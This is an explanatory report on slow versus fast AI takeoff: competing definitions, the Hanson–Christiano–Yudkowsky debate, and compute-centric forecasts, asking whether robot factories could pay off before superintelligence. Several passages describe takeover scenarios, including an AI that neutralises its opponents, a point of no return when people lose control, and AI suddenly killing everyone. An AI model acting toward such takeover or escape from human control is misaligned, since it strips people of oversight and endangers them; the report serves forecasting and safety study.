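# Slow and fast AI takeoff: would there be time to build useful robots and factories before a steep jump in capability?

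## What do "slow takeoff", "fast takeoff" and "the window" mean?

AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many accounts start it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Some forecasters expect the rise to take days or months, others expect decades, and a few expect no takeoff at all.

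The length of the period between useful AI and superintelligence matters for safety research and for the balance of power between states. It also affects whether a robot industry could grow up before superintelligence arrives, because robots and factories take time to design, build and pay off. If the period is very short, hardly anyone will have had time to put useful AI into machines.

Writers use "slow" and "fast" to mean different things. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue posted on a discussion forum, lists about a dozen senses. Its writer compiled it after finding that people who argued for one speed or the other often turned out, when pressed, to mean something unexpected.

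### Counting in clock time

The best-known scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which measures takeoff from the point when a machine reaches roughly human level. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom was interested in how much people could do in that time. Over decades, governments can react and engineers can test each stronger system before building the next, but over a few days the outcome depends largely on who is ahead when the takeoff starts.

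Bostrom also sets a very late end point for takeoff. It is "strong superintelligence", which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes him as defining by comparison with "contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group guide to his book, describes two milestones on the way there. The first is "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. The second is the level at which a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation. Someone who measures only to the point where AI outclasses the best human experts will report a shorter takeoff than Bostrom would from the same events.

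The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord also classify takeoffs by duration, but they use only two classes. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one lasts months, weeks or days. Bostrom would call both a six-month takeoff and a three-year takeoff "moderate", while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first "fast" and the second "slow". They also allow a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, which could come well before or well after machines far surpass people in ability. Popular usage is looser. The blogger daveshap, in *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, applies "fast takeoff" to steep progress spread over three years.

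### Counting in economic growth

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth, which avoids having to judge when a machine is as clever as a person. Takeoff is slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" ends before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles" begins. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. Christiano expected slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI would already have changed the economy a great deal before very powerful AI arrived.

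Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means growing 100 per cent. If world output rises from 100 to 200 over four years and then from 200 to 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow by this test. If output instead grows at an ordinary 3 per cent a year for four years, from 100 to about 113, and then doubles to about 226 in the fifth, the takeoff is fast. The slow case takes five years, and if machine ability rose from human level to strong superintelligence over those same years, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate.

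On this definition, fast takeoff means that slow takeoff doesn't happen. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles within a year, and names the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of takeoff. "No takeoff" rules out only this explosive growth, so it is compatible with superintelligent computers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for past takeoffs that were "fast" in Christiano's sense, meaning any doubling that took n years when no earlier doubling had taken 4n years or less. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, and again between 4000 and 3000 BC, though the records for the earlier case are sparse. In these estimates, every acceleration since the Bronze Age,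 including the Industrial Revolution, was "slow".

Tom Davidson turned the same idea into a sliding scale in his *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divides each doubling time of the world economy by the next. If the economy doubles in 24 years (about the current rate), then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Ratios of 4 or more count as fast, and 2 or less as slow. In the historical series he uses, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and all five since 1913 had ratios below 2.

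Set side by side, the definitions do not even time the same thing.

| Whose definition | What it measures | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days (months or years is "moderate") |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Time from near-human-level AI to AI far beyond people in almost all areas, or to an economy run almost wholly by AI | Years or decades | Months, weeks or days |
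| Christiano | Order of doublings in world output | A four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling begins | The one-year doubling comes without it |
| Davidson | Ratio of one doubling time to the next | 2 or less | 4 or more |

### Speed and smoothness

Many writers use "slow" when they mean "smooth". In a smooth, or continuous, takeoff, powerful AI arrives roughly when past progress would have led people to expect it. A discontinuity is an advance well above that trend. The AI forecaster Katja Grace measures its size in years of past progress, so a ten-year discontinuity is a sudden advance that would have taken ten years at the earlier rate.

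None of this determines how long a takeoff lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is almost level with the point a millimetre away but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. A commenter on the forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gives an example in which developers improve AI purely by training bigger models. The first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about three times as many. Progress is continuous, yet the two systems might appear a year apart. AI could also leap to human level overnight and then stay there for fifteen years, which would leave a great deal of time to build things.

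The terms also cause confusion about dates. That post tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because AI would speed up AI research throughout rather than only near the end. Christiano likewise wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean AI having a bigger effect on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a very fast takeoff, called that phrasing disingenuous in comments written in 2021. The start date of takeoff, its duration and its smoothness are separate quantities. For someone deciding whether to build a robot factory, the duration matters most. Smoothness helps indirectly, since a smooth climb gives investors a trend to extrapolate.

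### Capability and impact

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's summary of his work, draws another distinction, between "capabilities takeoff", the speed at which AI's abilities improve around AGI, and "impact takeoff", the speed at which AI's effect on the world grows. This distinction matters even more for physical industry. His *Takeoff speeds report* gives rough markers for AI's economic impact. The impact is significant when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP, and transformative when AI causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for example by making the economy grow around ten times as fast.

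AI's impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capability. Regulation or caution could keep very able AI out of most workplaces for decades, so that a fast rise in capability produces a slow rise in impact. If firms instead adopted each new generation more quickly than the last, impact would rise faster than capability. A lack of physical equipment can also limit impact. In the growth model that Davidson uses, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology are held fixed.

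GDP is an imperfect measure of AI takeoff. Davidson warns that economic signs may lag well behind dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) adds that GDP can be a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive, because that depends on how hard the technology is to build as well as on how good the AI is.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes at Planned Obsolescence, therefore prefers to look at physical technology directly. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive almost together. On the slow view, AI cannot fully take over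 its own improvement until machines have also automated the physical side of making AI, so the physical world changes visibly before then. Even on the slow view, Cotra thinks the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

Her contrast implies that, on the fast view, a large robot industry comes after the jump, if at all. On the slow view, the industry is one of the things that must be in place before the jump can happen, so the time available to build it depends partly on how well the building goes.

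### The window

In this report, *the window* is the period when AI does much valuable work but superintelligence has not yet arrived. It can open before AGI exists, because AI may earn a great deal while still failing at many things people do. The window can therefore be longer than the takeoff. One commenter on the post about the word "slow" proposes almost the same measure, the time from the first AI that could be transformatively useful to the first that is generally superhuman.

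Factories could keep running after the window closes. But a superintelligence might redesign the product, make the whole plant obsolete, or multiply the plant's output, so a firm's earlier estimates of its return would no longer be much use.

The end of the window may also be much steeper than the rest of it. A *steep jump* is a climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within about a year. Cotra and Piper's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* describes how one could happen without a break in the trend. A laboratory trains AI that can fully replace its staff, multiplies its workforce 100,000 times, and puts the new workers on AI research. A window might consist of eight years of gradual progress followed by one steep year. That last year would include most of the progress in AI but very little of the useful building time, because a firm that ordered a factory in response to the new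 abilities might still be pouring the foundations when the year ended.

The physical clock doesn't start when the window opens, either. AI can write software and draft contracts profitably for years before a robot can empty a dishwasher at a price anyone would pay. Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work. Davidson's includes looking at a leak and deciding second by second how to fix it, but not the physical part of the plumber's job. His standard for automation still works well for robots. He says AI can "readily" do a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year once it made them a priority. By that standard, the physical clock starts when a robot can fold shirts well enough that a laundry would buy it and move a few tables to fit it in, not when a robot folds one shirt on a stage.

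From there the test is a matter of addition. There is time to build useful robots and earn back their cost if

W ≥ D + L + P

where W is the length of the window and D is the delay from its opening until robots are useful. L is the lead time, the delay between deciding to build a factory and its first output. P is the payback time, or how long a machine must work before its savings equal its cost. With invented numbers, if robots become useful three years after the window opens, a factory takes two years and a robot needs two years to pay for itself, the window must last at least seven.

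The definition is vague about when AI begins to do "much" valuable work, but the exact date doesn't matter here. Moving the opening of the window a year earlier adds a year to both W and D, so W − D stays the same. That difference is the gap between the arrival of useful robots and the arrival of superintelligence, which must be at least L + P.

If W only just passes the test, by equaling D + L + P, only the very first robots off the line pay for themselves in time, because later robots have less of the window left to work in. With spare time S = W − D − L − P, a factory that makes q robots a year will make about q × S robots that earn back their cost before the window closes. Large numbers therefore need a long S or many factories. Builders could also gain time by starting a factory before robots are quite useful, so that L overlaps with D, but they would risk building it for a robot nobody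 wants. They would lose time if the factory had to wait for other new factories to supply its motors or gearboxes.

All of this concerns robots that do profitable work, which is the lower of two bars. The higher bar is an industry that can grow without human labour, with machines that mine the ore, refine the metal, make the motors and chips, and assemble both more machines and the plants that build them. A robot that stacks boxes in a warehouse can easily clear the lower bar without helping to make its own replacement. Once an industry clears the higher bar, its growth depends on its doubling time, the time it takes to double in size. Ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold, so for growth on that scale the window would have to include ten doubling times after self-reproduction began, plus the wait for robots good enough to do every job in the chain. Very fast physical growth of this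 kind is called an *industrial explosion*. Few people have studied the higher bar in engineering detail. Epoch AI could name only one public analysis that starts from explicit assumptions about AI and works out what it could then build, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system made by abundant robot labour.

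## How did forecasters argue about the window from 2014 to 2022?

Most of the arguments about takeoff that forecasters still use come from a debate between 2014 and 2022. Bostrom's 2014 book made a general case for a quick rise in AI capability, and the economist Robin Hanson rejected it in a review that year. Christiano restated the gradual case in 2018, and Yudkowsky answered him in 2021. They disagreed about how much weaker AI would change the world before the strongest AI arrived. They argued mostly about software and economic growth, but the time available for building robots depends on the same question.

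### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom started from an equation, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom expected effort to rise once machines reached human level, and resistance to fall or hold steady. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one.

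He had two reasons for expecting more effort. A human-level machine would attract money and researchers, and after crossover the machine would do most of the work of improving itself, so each improvement would add to the effort behind the next. His reasons for expecting low resistance were more speculative. A human-level machine might quickly read the whole internet and learn a great deal from it. Its owners could buy many times more hardware. If researchers had everything in place except one key insight, finding it might suddenly make the machine much more capable. Other ways of raising intelligence looked harder to him. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns, and people put vast effort into running organisations better, yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year.

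The equation does not determine how long the takeoff lasts, because that depends on how resistance changes. Suppose a machine supplies all its own effort, in proportion to its intelligence, which starts at 1 and at first grows by 1 unit a year. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 20 after three years. If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth stays at 1 unit a year, and intelligence reaches only 4 in the same time. If resistance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the formula gives infinite intelligence at the end of the first year. All three cases start at the same speed, so an observer could not tell from the speed at crossover which one was under way. Bostrom also never defined intelligence in a measurable way.

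Katja Grace, who wrote *Superintelligence 6*, found the case weak. She thought developers would use up the easy gains on the way to human level. By then, an AI that could read would have read most of the internet, and a project that could profit from cheap hardware would have bought it. Language models support her point about reading, since developers train them on huge amounts of internet text long before they can do most human work.

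That left the growth of effort, and Grace doubted that a project could easily reach crossover. For example, if Google made searching 10 per cent faster, its staff might save 0.05 per cent of their working time, because they spend only about 0.5 per cent of it on searches. Google would then make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, a very weak feedback loop. She allowed that this would be different for a company whose products helped with nearly everything its staff did. An AI company whose AI did most of its research would come close to that. Extra money may not help much either. Funding for renewable energy research in rich countries rose steeply in the early 1980s, but Grace saw surprisingly little relationship between the funding and the technologies' progress. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objected that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking.

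### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson had been debating takeoff with Yudkowsky since 2008. In his review of Bostrom's book, he accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people and might greatly speed up economic growth. He objected to what he called a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources starts out weaker than a single person with ordinary tools and becomes able to take over the world within weeks.

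Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that a system good at many tasks needs thousands of good parts. He did not see how one project could improve thousands of parts faster than everyone else combined. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps outsiders too. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it could not sell them to pay for its growth. Hanson compared the expectation that one project would pull ahead to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who pictures a single blacksmith forging it, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

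Hanson based his own forecast on economic history, which he divides into periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him predicting from these trends that the next transition, to an economy dominated by AI, would take roughly a decade, and that an even faster kind of growth might plausibly follow within a year or two. The critic who quotes him accepts that there is a trend but asks what rule justifies continuing it. That is a fair question, since history offers very few such transitions. Hanson also expects this transition to be a long way off. According to *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, written by an opponent, he thinks AGI could take a hundred years, because he extrapolates from the rate at which machines have replaced people in jobs.

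A ten-year transition would be long enough for the robots in the previous section's invented example, which needed seven years to arrive and pay for themselves. But Hanson's argument against a local explosion doesn't support the ten-year figure. The leading AI companies could all improve quickly together by copying each other, and the window would close just as early as if one company had reached superintelligence alone.

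### The slightly worse AI comes first

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In 2018 he argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build, so it would come first, and that it would have almost as large an effect. Weaker AI would therefore make the world economy grow by perhaps 50 per cent a year before stronger AI could make it grow by 100 per cent. Christiano thought the gap between the two would probably be years rather than months or decades. This is why he associated slow takeoff with AI having more impact sooner.

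Christiano argued that investors would prevent a sudden jump in capability. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collected six months of enormous profits. With investors looking for every such chance, someone would already have taken the intermediate step. By 2021 he was guessing that spending on AI and chip research would reach trillions of dollars a year before the most powerful systems arrived, and it is hard to pull far ahead of rivals in an industry of that size.

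He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it. In 2021 he described AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all further doublings would fit into the twelve months after the first. People who expect a gradual takeoff can therefore still expect a very steep end to the window, but they expect years of valuable AI before it, during which a robot industry could grow. Davidson later modelled a gradual takeoff and, according to Astral Codex Ten, estimated about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs and AI that can do them all.

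Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans build cities. If the AI just below human level resembled a chimpanzee, it would earn almost nothing, and the economic effects of its successor would take people by surprise. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. AI developers will try to make every system as useful as they can, so he expected usefulness to rise more evenly.

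### Precedents for a sudden speed-up

Christiano set his threshold for a fast takeoff at a level he thought history had never reached. Kokotajlo checked this in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) and found the two exceptions described in the previous section.

The doubling of output that came with agriculture counts as fast only on an estimate, because the data show no earlier doubling to compare it with. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, so at that pace it would have taken about 45,000 years. The threshold is 24,000 years, four times the length of the agricultural doubling.

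A third case almost qualified. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. However, it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, which was quick enough to satisfy the rule. World output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

These cases make it harder to treat slow takeoff as a law of economics, but they don't show how many years an AI takeoff would last, because both doublings took a thousand years or more. Christiano said a takeoff at his threshold would probably be like the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

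### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Later in 2020, Kokotajlo argued that world output is the wrong thing to measure. He cared most about what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI abilities could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but he saw no reason for the two to happen at the same time.

Economic growth could lag because much of the work is physical. To speed up the whole economy, firms may have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and chip plants, and then compete with older firms that have already paid for their equipment, which could take years. Politics and war can move faster. Kokotajlo pointed out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Cost could also delay growth, because an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers. A political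 faction might still find it worth the money.

He described two imaginary worlds in which economic output is a misleading guide to takeoff speed. In one, AI makes large profits for years and everybody can see what is coming, but firms deploy new technology so slowly that robots and self-driving cars developed several years earlier are only just becoming common when vastly stronger AI arrives. Growth leaps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test. In the other, a government takes over a country's main computing centres and produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so the takeoff counts as slow under the same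 test.

Kokotajlo used European colonialism as his historical example. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter objected that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by then. Britain's population grew 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 per cent in the next two centuries, and 0.76 per cent from 1700 to 1820. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, and agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

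His two imaginary worlds don't depend on that example, and the first is a serious problem for robot builders. In it, the robots work and customers want them, but they come too late because the factories and the roll-out take too long. A point of no return need not close the window, because robots could keep earning money after people had lost control of AI, for as long as superintelligence was still some way off.

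### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Christiano at length in September 2021. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, without a period of 30 or 300 per cent growth first.

Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's second premise, that slightly worse AI has almost as large an effect. He argued that a precursor can contain 95 per cent of a technology and have far less than 10 per cent of its impact. His favourite illustration was a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every generation is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction is about 22,000 times weaker after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, it is about 22,000 times stronger, even though the two reactors have almost identical designs. He thought AI could cross a similar threshold, going from mediocre to excellent at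 improving itself in perhaps a month or even an hour.

He also thought Christiano had missed the lesson of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to an ape's brain eventually allowed the ape's descendants to build nuclear power stations. He concluded that small changes can have enormous effects. A company that found one could immediately build a mind a hundred times as large by adding hardware, which evolution could not do.

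He expected so little growth beforehand because of regulation and slow adoption. In his view, AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly matter, because companies spend years getting permission to sell vaccines. He said the costs of aircraft and medical technology are mainly regulatory, and that the law already stops people from building houses. For physical products, he gave the example of a true self-driving car. The company that ends the world could build one with the same technology, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it for sale.

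Christiano replied that AI could help build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. He also expected self-driving cars to be common by then, so improving them would depend on whether their makers could install better software. Similarly, better software might make a robot already working in a warehouse much more useful overnight, without waiting for a new factory.

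Christiano's forecast for the last years before very powerful AI is less encouraging for robot makers. He expected chip manufacturing to expand so quickly that it pushed up the prices of its inputs. He thought steel production would probably stay level, and might fall, as manufacturers switched to making computers. Robot makers would compete with data centres for money and factory space just as AI was getting good enough to run their robots.

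Yudkowsky also denied that investors search every promising path, because inventions often come from places where few people are looking. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all spending on transport. When the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, its champion Go-playing program, other companies were spending billions on software, but hardly anyone was trying to build a similar system. Christiano answered that a large laboratory can leap ahead in a field where only individual programmers have worked, but not once rivals have spent trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

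Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on but could not agree on a bet. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's coding model of 2021, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and that its value would then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might bet on anything except that. He agreed that 10 per cent world economic growth clearly due to AI would look like the start of Christiano's story. But his theory allows for almost any amount of useful AI before the jump, and Christiano complained that this left little to test in advance. Christiano was right, though the theory could still be true. Steady improvement and strong sales of robots would be good evidence against Yudkowsky's view of regulation, but very little evidence about whether a jump was near.

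### Tripling or quadrupling

A later post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, raised a problem for Christiano's four-year test. AI can grow quickly for years while it is still too small to show in world GDP, and then make up most of GDP almost at once, so steady technical progress would look sudden in the figures.

Christiano's answer, in the discussion below the post, was a simple model. He treated AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 1, call AI output A, and let A multiply by g every year. Total output is about to double within a year when

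1 + gA = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1 ÷ (g − 2)

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when A is 1, meaning AI produces as much as all human workers together, and total output is 2. Four years earlier, A was 1/81 and total output was about 1.01, so the total has grown 1.98 times. Even a little growth in human output takes this past a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling starts when A is only 0.5. Total output has grown about 1.5 times in the four years before, so the takeoff is fast.

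| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Growth of total output in the four years before | Years since AI output was 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 2.9 times | 5.8 |
| 3 times | 1 | 2.0 times | 4.2 |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.8 |

The last column, the most useful for a robot builder, gives the time from when AI produces 1 per cent of what people produce to the start of the first one-year doubling. The model has no date for superintelligence, which could arrive before or after that doubling.

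The result changes if AI and human work are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Suppose AI can do only half of a job. If it does that half ten times as fast as a person, it multiplies the worker's output by about 1.8. If it is ten thousand times as fast, it multiplies output by almost exactly 2, because the human half then takes nearly all the time. AI therefore adds a lot to output early on, then little more until it can do the other half. This spreads growth over more years and makes a slow takeoff more likely. In many jobs the other half is physical, which gives firms a strong reason to buy robots as soon as robots can do it.

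Christiano thought that even modest complementarity between AI and human labour would slow takeoff significantly. For example, AI might manage short tasks but still need people for long ones, and he gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that this alone would produce a clearly slow takeoff. He also expected capital to cause delays, since doubling labour does not double research output if the number of computers stays the same. Another commenter thought complementarity would be too low to matter and called this question a crux of the disagreement. Christiano saw some merit in that view because full automation has large advantages.

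He named one effect that pushes strongly the other way. Most people do not work in AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. AI would still be a tiny part of the world economy at that point, and the physical economy would have had little time to change.

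### The odds they gave

Several participants put numbers on a fast takeoff, but they used different definitions.

| Who | What counts as fast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | A one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it | 30% |
| Christiano, later | The same | 40–50% |
| Christiano, during the debate with Yudkowsky | The more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky describes | 10–20% |
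| Kokotajlo | Fast in the ordinary, intuitive sense | 70% |
| Kokotajlo | Christiano's doubling test | About 85% |
| Yudkowsky, as a commenter guessed | Not defined | 80%, with 5% for slow and 15% for something else |

Yudkowsky gave no figure. His colleague Rob Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of a slow takeoff, by the doubling test, at far less than 30 per cent because it requires many things to go right. Somebody must build AI that can double the economy, that AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years, businesses must use it across many industries, and regulators must let them.

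These numbers also depend on when powerful AI arrives. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI has little time to double the economy first. Christiano thought people who found slow takeoff hard to imagine mostly expected transformative AI in the 2020s, while he thought the 2030s were more likely.

When he moved from 30 per cent to 40–50 per cent, he put almost all of that probability on worlds very close to the boundary. His probability for the most abrupt scenarios, which Bensinger had compared to teleportation, fell below 10 per cent, so the move was a smaller concession to the other side than it sounds. Worlds on either side of the boundary can have windows of similar length. In the simple model, a slow takeoff becomes a fast one if AI output grows 3.5 times a year instead of 3, but this shortens the four years between AI reaching 1 per cent of human output and the first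 one-year doubling by only about ten months.

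## How long would the window last, according to the models?

Since 2023, forecasters have built several quantitative models of takeoff. Most estimate its duration by dividing how much AI must improve to get from one milestone to another by how fast developers improve it, with growing help from AI itself. Typical estimates range from under two years to about seven, partly because the models measure between different milestones.

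Later modellers have borrowed a good deal from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI meets his standard only if it can do the tasks and there are enough computers to run a copy for everyone it would replace. Workers receive about half of the world's yearly output of roughly $100 trillion, so AI that did a fifth of their work would already be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the 20 per cent starting point is fairly arbitrary, but he thought a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5 per cent, and that by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy.

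### The size of the gap

Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer finds a way to train the same system with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

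Davidson acknowledges that his evidence for this is thin. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Judging from what each could do, he guesses that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, a total increase of nearly 100,000 times. Data on brain size suggest a much smaller gap. He reads them as showing that a 10 per cent larger brain adds about 5 IQ points. If the trend held that far, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough. Training an AI with an equivalent advantage might take only 10 to 100 times as much computation.

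The brain comparison puts all minds on a single scale, but AI's abilities are very uneven. A system that never sleeps and remembers everything could automate a fifth of cognitive work while it was still very bad at much of the rest, leaving a wide gap between 20 and 100 per cent automation. Some jobs might also need AI that can plan over months, and training on month-long tasks takes far more computation than training on ten-second ones. However, automating part of a job is awkward. If firms can use AI only once it does nearly everything a worker does, the 20 per cent mark will come shortly before the 100 per cent mark.

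The gap also can't be wider than the distance from today's AI to AGI. Davidson therefore thinks a takeoff lasting decades is plausible only if AGI is extremely hard to build. Otherwise, AI that earns trillions of dollars would attract so much investment and help so much with research that AGI would follow within about ten years.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI development and the world economy affect each other, uses the same gap. Between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete,

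share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀) ÷ G

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can do at the start, C is effective compute, C₀ is the level of effective compute at which that share begins to rise, and G is the size of the gap, counted in tenfold increases. If f₀ is close to zero and G is 4, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 25 per cent of tasks. If G is 8, each automates 12.5 per cent, so automation takes twice as long at the same rate of growth in compute.

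The two models differ in how they set that rate. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can do about 6 per cent of tasks and then raise their spending at rates he takes from past industrial booms. In GATE, Epoch AI calculates the choices of a planner who wants people to consume as much as possible over the long run. The planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary machinery, and incurs a penalty for expanding any kind of equipment too quickly. Users set the gap and the penalties, so the length of the window depends on their settings. Epoch AI considers GATE's numerical predictions much less reliable than the general patterns it produces.

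### The speed of the crossing

In Davidson's model, the effective compute behind the largest training run has three components:

effective compute = money spent on computation × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Davidson first works out how fast people would cross the gap if nobody used the new AI for anything except demonstrations. He expects worldwide spending on AI chips to double about every three years, as does the computation a dollar buys, at least at first. He expects algorithms to double in efficiency about every 2.2 years. The growth rates of these three add together. Developers can also triple the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run each year, until that share reaches a limit. Effective compute therefore grows about fivefold a year at the start and about two and a half times a year later on, so a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years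 to cross. A fuller version of the calculation, with more bottlenecks, gives twelve.

Help from AI shortens this a great deal. Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in research. The researchers move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and output doubles. AI can also do its own half in far larger quantities than people ever did. That raises output further, but only up to a point, because the human half holds everything up. Davidson guesses that the extra gain is at most fourfold, which makes eightfold in all. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

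1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The help is a factor of between 1.25 and about 2 when the crossing starts, at 20 per cent automation, and between 4 and 64 near the end, at 75 per cent. With his best guesses for every input, the crossing takes about five years instead of twelve.

The model's well-known three-year figure comes from running it 10,000 times with different inputs. Davidson excluded combinations which implied that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or more than 5 per cent of research and development. This narrowed the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and cut the duration to four years. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which cut it to three. The median is 4.3 years when measured from 20 to 100 per cent of the tasks in AI research, because AI reaches 20 per cent sooner there.

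A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5 years. Davidson's own estimate is wider. He kept the median at three years but gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take less than four months, mostly because of a possible sudden jump in ability, and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than twenty years, because the model leaves out many of the delays in developing and using AI.

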